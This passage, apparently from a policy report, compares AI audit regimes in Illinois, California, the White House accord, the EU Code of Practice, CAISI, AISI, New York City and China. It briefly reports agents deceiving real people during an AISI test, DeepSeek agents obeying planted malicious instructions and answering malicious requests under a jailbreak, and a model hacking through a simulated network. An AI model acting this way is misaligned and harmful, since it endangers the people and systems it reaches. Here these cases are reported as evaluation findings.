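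Lawyers disagree about how much the audit covers. DLA Piper (2026) thinks it covers only the act's section on the framework, while other firms think it covers the whole act. If DLA Piper is right, an auditor would not have to check whether the developer reported serious incidents to the state within the required 72 hours. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and most other summaries describe an audit of compliance and internal controls. Mondaq says the audits examine "model risks and mitigations", which sounds like a test of the model itself.

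The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for checking whether a company followed its own procedures, but there are no agreed equivalents for judging whether a frontier model is dangerous. The act appears to set no minimum length or depth for an audit, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both comply. An AAL-2 audit at the estimated minimum of $1 million would cost the smallest company the act covers about 0.2% of its annual revenue.

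The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials can get the full report on request. The act exempts some information from the state's freedom-of-information law, so journalists may be unable to get more than the summary. Someone in the state government therefore has to request each report and have the expertise to read it.

To penalize a developer for a bad audit, the attorney general has to take it to court. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Private citizens cannot sue under the act, except over retaliation against whistleblowers. A developer that skipped its first audit could face a penalty no larger than the price of an AAL-2 audit, though it would also have to explain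 itself to customers and the press.

If the leading model keeps changing about every seven weeks, it will change around seven times between one Illinois audit and the next. An auditor could sample several past releases and check whether the developer followed its plan each time, but the findings would usually come too late to affect those releases.

### California and New York: disclosure without a mandatory audit

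California's SB 53, from September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, from December 2025, cover much the same developers as the Illinois law and also require them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under SB 53, a large developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its assessment of catastrophic risk, but it can comply by stating that it used none.

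SB 53's supporters describe its approach as "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. Singer and colleagues explain this approach as a response to an evidence dilemma. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure gives legislators evidence for later laws. But Singer and colleagues also think California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, because the state can verify little without people who have the skills to do it.

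California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. New York's RAISE Act, as introduced in 2025, also appears to have required a yearly outside audit of compliance. The enacted law does not, and the reasons for that change are less well documented than those for California's.

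Less than a year after SB 53 became law, Illinois adopted an audit requirement with support from a leading developer. The requirement starts two years earlier than the one California had dropped.

California's later audit bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate who may do audits but don't require any developer to have one. Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards and list remedies for any deficiencies, according to Mondaq.

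A developer should not have to pay for the same work twice. SB 813 directs the state to accept companies' existing audits under substantially similar requirements, once someone has checked them for gaps. A developer might be able to use much of its Illinois audit in California. Companies could also reuse audits under general standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organization manages AI. An auditor who relies on such an audit still has to check whether it addressed catastrophic risk at all.

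After signing both bills, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18, 2026, to speed up their implementation. The state must publish the criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and open its registry of auditors that year. Mondaq gives both May 1 and December 1 as the registry's deadline. Registration still won't be compulsory until 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin.

The order also asked experts for advice on four stronger measures: placing IVOs inside frontier companies, having them verify the companies' frameworks and risk assessments, creating a "kill switch" that the government would verify, and requiring reports of more incidents in which developers lose control of a model. The resulting plan calls for mandatory state standards and testing. If legislators adopted it, developers would lose the choice they now have under SB 813, and the state would set at least part of the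 test.

### Two voluntary arrangements in Washington

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, that asks developers to give the government early access to advanced models. The arrangement is voluntary (Fortune, 2026). The order sets no computing threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify.

The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Evaluators need roughly four weeks to design and debug their own tests, so 14 days would have been too short, and 30 is just enough if officials get the full period.

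Outsiders can't tell what the government tests for. In August, officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework for these reviews, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Some in the industry feared that companies left out of the briefing would stay away from the reviews because they knew too little about them. Secrecy may make it harder for developers to train models to pass the tests, but customers who hear that a model was reviewed can't know what that means.

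The White House accord of September 29 uses private auditors instead of government testers. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. The leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The one-page accord commits the companies to four layers of checks. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including whether the models break into other systems. An internal team will make sure this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will independently assess the same thing, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports and ensure that problems get fixed. The auditor's task, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and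 Industry Leaders*, is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

That wording doesn't say who decides what the controls are intended to do. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the document names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies promise to meet and agree on standards, and the accord suggests that legislators might one day turn its steps into law. Meanwhile, a company could keep its promise by hiring either an accounting firm to check that its alarms work or a research group to try to get past them.

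On December 3, administration officials met the signatories, and the White House issued the statement that set the companies' December and January deadlines. CNA quotes the outside auditor's task as "to monitor model safety". According to a longer quotation in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the companies would also, by December 31, announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor their models' alignment. The roadmap can set later dates for the controls, so the new auditors may at first have little more than plans to examine. The companies only "aim to" have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027.

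The term "model safety" in the December statement sounds broader than the accord's check on controls. Neither document specifies whether the auditor must test a model or can rely on the company's own results, or whether the public will see any findings. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so an auditor who finds a serious fault can only report it to the company's board and hope the directors act.

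### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society. The act presumes that a model poses such risks if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The act gives little detail on what developers must do, so the European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025.

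Signing the code is voluntary. According to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, the incentive to sign is a "presumption of conformity," meaning that regulators treat a company that follows the code as complying with the act. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance in some other way. Meta refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral supported the code.

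Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, test for them and compare the results with limits it set in advance. If a risk exceeds its limit, the company must reduce it and assess it again. The company also sends the EU AI Office a report justifying the release. Companies choose their own limits, but setting them in advance makes them harder to relax as a launch date approaches.

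#### When a company needs outside evaluators

Under the code, signatories are expected to have qualified outside evaluators test a model, as well as their own staff. The evaluators need knowledge of the risk in question, experience of testing models and adequate security. This is closer to an audit of the system than what the Illinois law requires, because the evaluators test the model directly. The company still decides whether to release the model.

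One of the two exemptions lets a company do without outside evaluators for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has already found acceptable. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm and know of no difference in design or use that would increase the risk.

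This spares developers a full round of outside testing for every small update and frees scarce evaluators for models that have changed more. But the comparison can miss dangerous differences between models. Newer models gain more from large token budgets, so two models could score the same on a quick test with a small budget even though the newer one is much better at a long cyberattack. The developer makes the comparison itself, so outsiders may not learn until after release that a model was more dangerous than its reference.

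A company is also exempt if it looks for a qualified evaluator early and finds none. A public call that stays open for 20 working days is one way to show that it searched. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, this exemption could matter a great deal, especially for risks that only one or two teams can test. A company could make its search fail by offering poor access or an awkward schedule, so the AI Office would need to examine the call's terms as well as its length.

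Smaller companies may ask the AI Office for help, which gives them an alternative to going without.

#### Time, computing and access

The code is more specific about testing conditions than any of the American laws. Under the code, evaluation teams should have enough time to design, debug, run and analyze their tests. It gives 20 working days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods, so a company could defend a shorter period for a narrow question, and an evaluator could ask for longer on a hard one. None of the 2025 and 2026 testing windows listed earlier was clearly as long as 20 working days.

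Under the code, computing budgets should allow long runs, several runs at once and repeats. Teams also need engineers who can spot when a software fault or refusal makes a model look less capable than it is. Where a test requires it, teams should have access to the model's internals and to a version with the fewest safeguards. These provisions address many of the causes of false negatives described earlier, but the code doesn't specify amounts in tokens or euros.

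After release, signatories should give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced model versions, including ones with minimal safeguards, unless similarly safe models are available, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies must publish how they select evaluators and may use the results only to assess systemic risk. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith, and to let them publish within 30 working days unless the risk justifies a longer delay.

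The EU's code gives the public less information than it gives regulators. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if that is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and they are exempt for a similarly safe model. CSET criticizes this for limiting how far outsiders can check a developer's safety practices. Illinois, by contrast, requires developers to publish a summary of every yearly audit.

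Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model for itself and order a recall. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, 200 times the maximum penalty for a repeat violation in Illinois.

### Following a safety plan and being safe

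An auditor can confirm that a company fully followed its safety plan and still know little about whether its model is safe. Suppose the plan requires the company to test each new model on a simulated network, with 10 million tokens per attempt, and lets a committee approve the release if every attempt fails. The model fails every attempt, and the committee approves the release. A compliance auditor would check the records and report that the company did what it promised.

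An auditor of the system would also ask whether 10 million tokens was enough. If breaking in takes at least 30 million tokens, as on one of AISI's networks, even a capable model will fail every attempt and the committee will approve its release. An auditor who only compares conduct with the plan has no reason to report this mistake, because it is in the plan itself.

Conversely, a company might skip the committee meeting and release a harmless model. A compliance auditor should report this, even though it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous, because a company that ignores its rules for a safe model may also ignore them for a dangerous one.

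A compliance check would probably miss the kind of problem METR raised with Anthropic's staff survey. If Anthropic's plan had called for the survey, a compliance auditor could have stopped after confirming that it took place. METR asked whether the answers supported the conclusion, and judging that required researchers who understood the subject.

Starting with compliance still makes sense. Auditors can check it using documents and interviews, and two competent teams would probably agree on whether a committee met but would be less likely to agree on whether a model is safe. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that reliable measurement is notoriously difficult and that experts agree little about which risks matter most. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends mandatory disclosure as the right starting point because AI changes faster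 than detailed rules can. A legal duty to follow a published plan also makes it harder for a company to abandon its promises when they become expensive.

A drawback of SB 315 is that a company can pass its audit more easily by promising less. A plan that commits a developer to "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break, while one that specifies 50 million tokens, three outside teams and a four-week window can be broken in many ways. The more careful company could therefore receive the worse audit result. Legislators could address this by requiring plans to state measurable limits, as the EU's code does, or by asking auditors to comment on the plan as well as on compliance with it.

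OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators, by contrast, cover parts of the system in depth but not whether the company follows its own safety practices, which is what an Illinois auditor would check. The two kinds of work could support each other if the compliance auditor could read the evaluators' full reports and see how the company responded.

The mandatory standards that California's panel proposes would let auditors measure a developer against limits the developer did not set. The state would then have to decide how much help with a weapon a model may give, how many tokens an evaluator should use and when a new model makes an old test obsolete. Current American laws leave those decisions to developers. To take them over, a state would need technical staff who could keep revising the standards as models improve.

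## How an audit's stated aims decide which risks it examines

Governments set up audit regimes for different reasons. A national government might fear losing a technological race, while a city might want fair hiring. The two could test the same chatbot and publish results with nothing in common.

### From aim to finding

Officials turn an aim into a list of risks. For each risk, they or the auditors set a criterion that separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones. Auditors then choose tests to check whether the criterion is met, and report the results.

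Suppose a health ministry wants to keep a medical chatbot from harming patients. Officials list two risks, wrong doses and missed emergencies, and decide that the chatbot must recognize 99% of emergencies. Auditors write 1,000 emergency cases, and the chatbot recognizes 994. Because the officials didn't list leaks of patients' records, the audit has no criterion or test for them, and the report doesn't mention them. Adding another 10,000 emergency cases would make the 99.4% figure more precise but wouldn't test for leaks.

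Auditors sometimes find a risk they weren't looking for. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two practice networks when agents began to deceive real people. But an audit can reveal a harm outside its stated aims only if that harm can show up in the tests it runs, and a hacking exercise won't reveal that a model marks down older job applicants.

Comparing an institution's founding documents with the evaluations it later published shows how closely real regimes follow this chain.

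### The United States: security and competition

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the Biden-era AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives CAISI two aims, national security and American competitiveness. For security, CAISI is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. For competitiveness, it is to assess how widely people use foreign systems and the state of international AI competition, and to defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

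Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risks toward innovation, speed and competitiveness, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the core mission had stayed the same under a new name.

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models support both readings.

| Models | Published | What CAISI reported |
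|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Ability, cost, resistance to attacks, Chinese government narratives, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Late 2025 | Ability, censorship in several languages, adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Ability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Ability, resistance to attacks, refusal of dangerous requests |
| Kimi K3 (with AISI) | July 2026 | Hacking ability, safeguards against hacking |

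For its 2025 report on DeepSeek, CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 sets of tests. Much of this was ordinary safety work, including two tests that a safety institute with no interest in competition might also have run. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents using leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

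Other parts of the report follow from the new aims. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, and that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. It also found that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Downloads matter to safety because a popular model's faults affect more people, but a price difference is not evidence of danger. None of the key findings concerns discrimination or privacy, and neither topic appears in the founding statement.

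CAISI's stated aims influenced what it measured more than what it found. Lutnick said the 2025 report showed that "American AI dominates". Seven months later, however, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models but cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), no publicly known attack hijacked the Chinese model.

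An audit's aim can also affect how evaluators test the risks it covers. To rank DeepSeek V4 Pro fairly against its rivals, CAISI gave every model the same agent software and a fixed token budget (one million tokens, by a weighted count, for the hacking challenges). A fixed budget suits a comparison between countries, but it can lead evaluators to underestimate the worst a model could do. In their joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability, CAISI (2026) and AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on a simulated company network, and the model broke all the way through in one of ten attempts. With a much smaller limit, they might have reported that the model couldn't break through.

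The later reports also cover less than the founding statement sets out. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found heavy censorship in Chinese and little in English, Spanish or Arabic. The three reports from 2026 contain no results on censorship or Chinese government narratives, although countering foreign influence was still one of CAISI's purposes.

### The United Kingdom: a new name and a shorter list

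The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four broad initial priorities for the institute's evaluations: abilities that could help criminals and attackers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. In the same announcement, Kyle said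 that the institute's work "won't change".

Both statements could be true if the institute had never done much work on bias, and its early results suggest that it hadn't. In May 2024, nine months before the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* presented tests of five public models. The institute had asked the models more than 600 questions about chemistry and biology, set them hacking challenges, given them software tasks to do as agents, and tried to break their safeguards. It published no results on bias. But it published only a selection of its results, and around that time it still listed effects on society among the targets of its tests, so it may have done work on bias that it didn't publish.

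AISI also continued some research on society after the name change. In April 2026 it published a study by the Human Influence team on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This fits the concerns about manipulation and psychological effects in the founding document. Loss of control also stayed in the remit. In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) warned that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

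Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected to dropping the focus on bias. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he feared the change would leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) answered that his department was dealing with bias through other programs, naming its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias. Funding remedies may be useful, but it doesn't replace an institute that can get leading models from their developers and test them before release. The renaming probably removed few existing tests, but it made the institute less likely to ever add the ones it had promised in 2023.

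### The European Union: the same law with different lists

The EU's Code of Practice changed its list of risks while the law behind it, the AI Act, stayed the same. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code's first draft, from November 2024, named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

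The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) shortened the compulsory list to four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to an optional list. The draft's aims still included a high level of protection for fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law.

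Supporters of the shorter list could point to the words "specific to". Discrimination is arguably not specific to the most capable models, because a small, old model can also discriminate against job applicants. Opponents could point to the mention of fundamental rights in the same definition. In late March 2025 the Financial Times reported on a letter to the Commission from members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the act. They called it dangerous and undemocratic to use a code to narrow a law that legislators had already agreed on. Digital rights groups, including CDT's European office, made similar objections.

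The final code of July 2025 is a compromise. It keeps the four compulsory risks, but according to CSET, companies are also expected to identify any other systemic risks their models pose to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Besides a model's capabilities, they have to consider factors such as its tendency to make things up and how closely people supervise it.

A company can still look for further risks, conclude that none is systemic, and test for only the four specified risks. Developers have tested selectively before. In a review CSET cites, fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. If companies skipped even those tests when the choice was theirs, a duty to identify other risks will achieve little unless the AI Office challenges companies that find none.

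### New York City: one ratio for hiring

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that scores or screens job applicants. Since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate by dividing the number of people selected by the number who applied, then divides that rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 80 of 200 men (40%) and 45 of 150 women (30%), the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors calculate ratios for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

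The city set no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with Local Law 144. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may be a sign of discrimination.

Anyone with the data can check the arithmetic, so two auditors should get the same answer. But the ratio can be misleading for small groups. If a tool selects 40% of the men and eight of 20 women, the ratio is 1.0, but if it selects six women instead, the ratio falls to 0.75. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool is any good, since software that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1.0 for every large group.

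The groups covered by the audit do not include age or disability, although the city's human rights law forbids discrimination on both grounds. The council based the groups on the categories of sex, race and ethnicity that large employers already report to the federal government. A tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could therefore go through its yearly audit without the report mentioning age.

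Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, since it covers a tool only if the tool largely replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that has published nothing uses such a tool.

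In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so they have little reason to complain.

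### China: pass rates for content

China's national standard for the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but developers use it to prepare the security assessment they must file before they offer a chatbot to the public. A developer may do the assessment itself or hire an outside organization, but only an outside assessment resembles an audit.

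The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system, damage to the country's image, separatism, terrorism and obscenity. Nine are kinds of discrimination, including by ethnicity, religion, sex, age, occupation and health. The rest cover business offenses such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and answers too inaccurate for sensitive services such as medical advice.

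Each stage of the assessment has a sample size and a pass mark.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | From a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
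| Questions the model should answer | From a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The limit in the last row is worth copying. A chatbot that refused everything would do very well on most safety tests, and the limit stops a developer from passing with one.

The 90% pass mark applies to all the answers together, so a model can pass despite failing on one risk. The question bank needs at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. If a bank of 2,000 has 50 questions on age discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25, answer everything else acceptably, and pass with 97.5%. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, although 25 questions are too few to measure a low failure rate.

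The tests are also much better at catching common faults than rare ones. A model that gives an unacceptable answer to one question in 12 will probably pass. That rate may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but not for instructions on spreading a disease. The list of 31 risks has no separate entry for help with biological weapons or for a model that escapes its developer's control.

### Arguments over narrow scope

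The lists in these five regimes overlap surprisingly little.

| Regime | Weapons and hacking | Loss of control | Discrimination | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Yes | Not named in its founding statement | Not named | Foreign influence |
| AISI | Yes | Yes | Not since 2025 | No |
| EU code | Yes | Yes | If the company identifies it as a systemic risk | Only as harmful manipulation |
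| New York City | No | No | Sex, race and ethnicity, in hiring only | No |
| China's standard | No separate entry | No separate entry | Yes | Yes |

With a short list of risks, auditors can define each one exactly, build good tests for it and repeat the tests on every new model. They also need fewer kinds of specialist, which matters when specialists are scarce. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) argues that CAISI has the right focus and lacks only the capacity to pursue it.

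Some bodies are also better placed than others to examine certain risks. The founding document of the UK's institute makes this case for security, because weapons tests can require secret knowledge that only governments hold. A university or charity can test a chatbot for bias with public data, but it can't ask weapons scientists to check whether a model's instructions would work. A government institute that spent half its time on work others could do, such as testing for bias, would neglect security tests that only governments can run.

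This argument depends on someone else examining the other risks. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, says the US government's focus on national security is overshadowing risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Outsiders who want to examine those risks have less access than CAISI, to which developers often give models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

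Narrow audits can also reassure people about risks that nobody examined. An applicant who reads that a hiring tool passed a "bias audit" may assume that the auditor checked for bias against disabled people.

A rough calculation shows when it is worth checking for more risks but examining each less thoroughly. Suppose a model has five possible faults, all equally harmful and each with a 2% chance of being present. An audit looks for some or all of them and finds nothing.

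| Audit | Chance of finding a fault it looks for | Chance that the model still has a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the five faults | 90% | 2.8% |
| Four of the five, in more depth | 99% | 2.1% |
| All five | 90% | 1.0% |
| All five, in less depth | 80% | 2.0% |
| All five, in much less depth | 60% | 4.0% |

In the narrow audit, most of the remaining danger comes from the fifth fault, which nobody looked for. Testing for it reduces the danger more than perfecting the other four tests, even if the auditor has to work somewhat less thoroughly. But an auditor who spreads the same effort too thinly across all five faults leaves more danger than one who ignores the fifth. This also assumes that the faults are equally harmful. If four could kill thousands of people and the fifth would only annoy customers, the auditor should leave the fifth out.

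### What would have happened without the stated aims

An institution's aims may seem to explain a gap in an audit that a small budget or a lack of good tests would have caused anyway. One way to separate these causes is to look for cases where the aims changed but the tests didn't, or the reverse.

The tests for hacking, biology and safeguards don't depend on the new American or British aims. In November 2024, when both institutes still had "safety" in their names, they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological knowledge, hacking, software development and the strength of its safeguards. They preferred these tests partly for practical reasons. A computer can grade a hacking challenge, and a biology question usually has an answer that experts accept. Discrimination, by contrast, often shows up only when an employer or a bank uses a model on real people. The UK institute's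 founding document had already suggested studying some effects on society after release, with data on how people use the models.

The lack of good tests is only part of the explanation. BBQ, a public set of questions that checks models for social stereotypes, has existed since 2021, and developers have reported results on it. BBQ is imperfect, but so are the hacking puzzles written for students that AISI used in 2024.

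The stated aims most clearly affected the coverage of cost, adoption and Chinese government narratives. All three correspond to tasks in CAISI's founding statement, and President Trump's AI Action Plan also directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI was able to measure how often models repeat a foreign government's narratives with about $10 million a year, so its small budget alone doesn't explain why it published nothing on discrimination.

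Budgets seem to affect how much evaluators find more than which risks they examine. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, while the Associated Press puts the budget gap at about eight to one. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on several recent models list vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Both institutes look for such vulnerabilities, so the difference is probably due more to money, staff and access than to aims.

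The reason an audit examines some risks and not others is sometimes mundane. CAISI and AISI ran only some of their hacking tests on Kimi K3 because of the way its developer hosted the model. In New York, the council chose groups based on the data employers already had. The EU's list changed twice under the same law, so it depended on who won the argument over what the law meant. China's list closely matches its government's aims, but without a comparable standard written for a different purpose, no one can tell how much of the match comes from those aims and how much from bad answers being easy to count.

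Officials also decide which findings the public sees. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The five reports described above all examine Chinese models and include American ones only for comparison. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the president's executive order. Two more reports on Chinese models still came out in July. The Associated Press reported that by November the center had stopped publishing research, had a new name that included "Super Intelligence", and was reporting informally to a White House office.

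CAISI may therefore have examined American models for risks that don't appear in its public reports. A customer choosing between an American and a Chinese model can read in detail about the Chinese model's weaknesses, but for the American model has to rely mostly on the developer's account and whatever AISI and private evaluators have published.

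## Whether audits harm competitiveness

CAISI is responsible for both safety and keeping American companies ahead, but many people in industry think thorough audits make these aims conflict. They worry that an audited company will spend money, lose time and reveal secrets while its rivals carry on as before.

### The case for lighter audits

An audit costs a developer the auditor's fee and the time of engineers, who have to stop work to prepare access and answer questions. If testing takes a month, the company loses a month of sales while a rival launches. It also has to show outsiders the methods that give it its lead. A start-up pays about as much as a large company for the same tests, so requiring audits can protect large companies from new competitors. Foreign developers beyond the law's reach face none of these burdens. If one of them takes the lead as a result, no independent auditor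 will have examined the world's best model, and strict audits will have made everyone less safe.

Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2025 that the country needs sensible regulation that doesn't slow it down. Wang and Bequelin, in *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos*, say that almost every serious proposal to restrain American AI companies meets the objection that it would help China. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Boniface de Champris of the trade association CCIA Europe called the EU's Code of Practice overly prescriptive and said that "companies are left in the dark" with so little time to prepare. Eunews (2025) reported that Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, called "closing the innovation gap and cutting red tape" key to Europe's productivity.

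### Fees and the size of the company

An audit of a given scope costs about the same regardless of the developer's revenue. The table shows three yearly audit bills as a share of revenue. The first two are estimated starting prices for a limited and a moderate audit, and the third is an example of what a deeper audit might cost.

| Developer's yearly revenue | $300,000 | $1 million | $5 million |
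|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 6% | 20% | 100% |
| $50 million | 0.6% | 2% | 10% |
| $500 million (the Illinois threshold) | 0.06% | 0.2% | 1% |
| $20 billion | 0.0015% | 0.005% | 0.025% |

These figures exclude the developer's staff time. GAO, which investigates government programs for Congress, reported in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) that auditors' fees made up almost half of the total cost of compliance in American audits of companies' financial controls. If AI audits follow the same pattern, a $1 million audit would cost the smallest company covered by the Illinois law a total of about $2 million, or 0.4% of its revenue.

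An audit at that price could use up a start-up's budget, but the Illinois duty doesn't apply to start-ups with little revenue. The EU's code has no revenue threshold, but few small companies can afford to train a model large enough for the code to cover. Start-ups are more likely to face the cost when a large customer or an insurer insists on an audit. Many build on a bigger developer's model, so they could rely on that developer's audit and pay only for a check of what they added.

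### What a delay costs

Delaying a release can cost a developer far more than the audit fee. Suppose a new model would raise the sales of a developer with $500 million in revenue by 20%, or $100 million a year. Each week of delay would cost about $1.9 million in sales, and four weeks would cost $7.7 million, nearly eight times the price of a $1 million audit. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the same 20% increase would mean losing about $308 million in sales over four weeks. The loss of profit would be smaller, and some customers would buy later, but others might sign a long contract with a rival. A large developer therefore has much more reason to bargain for a shorter testing window than for a lower fee.

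An audit can take longer than the delay it causes. The yearly audits in Illinois review what a company has already done, so they need not hold up any release. Tests before release can overlap with the developer's own, and embedded evaluators can start while a model is still in training. The delay is longest when an evaluator gets access only after the model is finished and then finds a problem that needs fixing, though part of that delay is due to the problem itself.

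### Trade secrets

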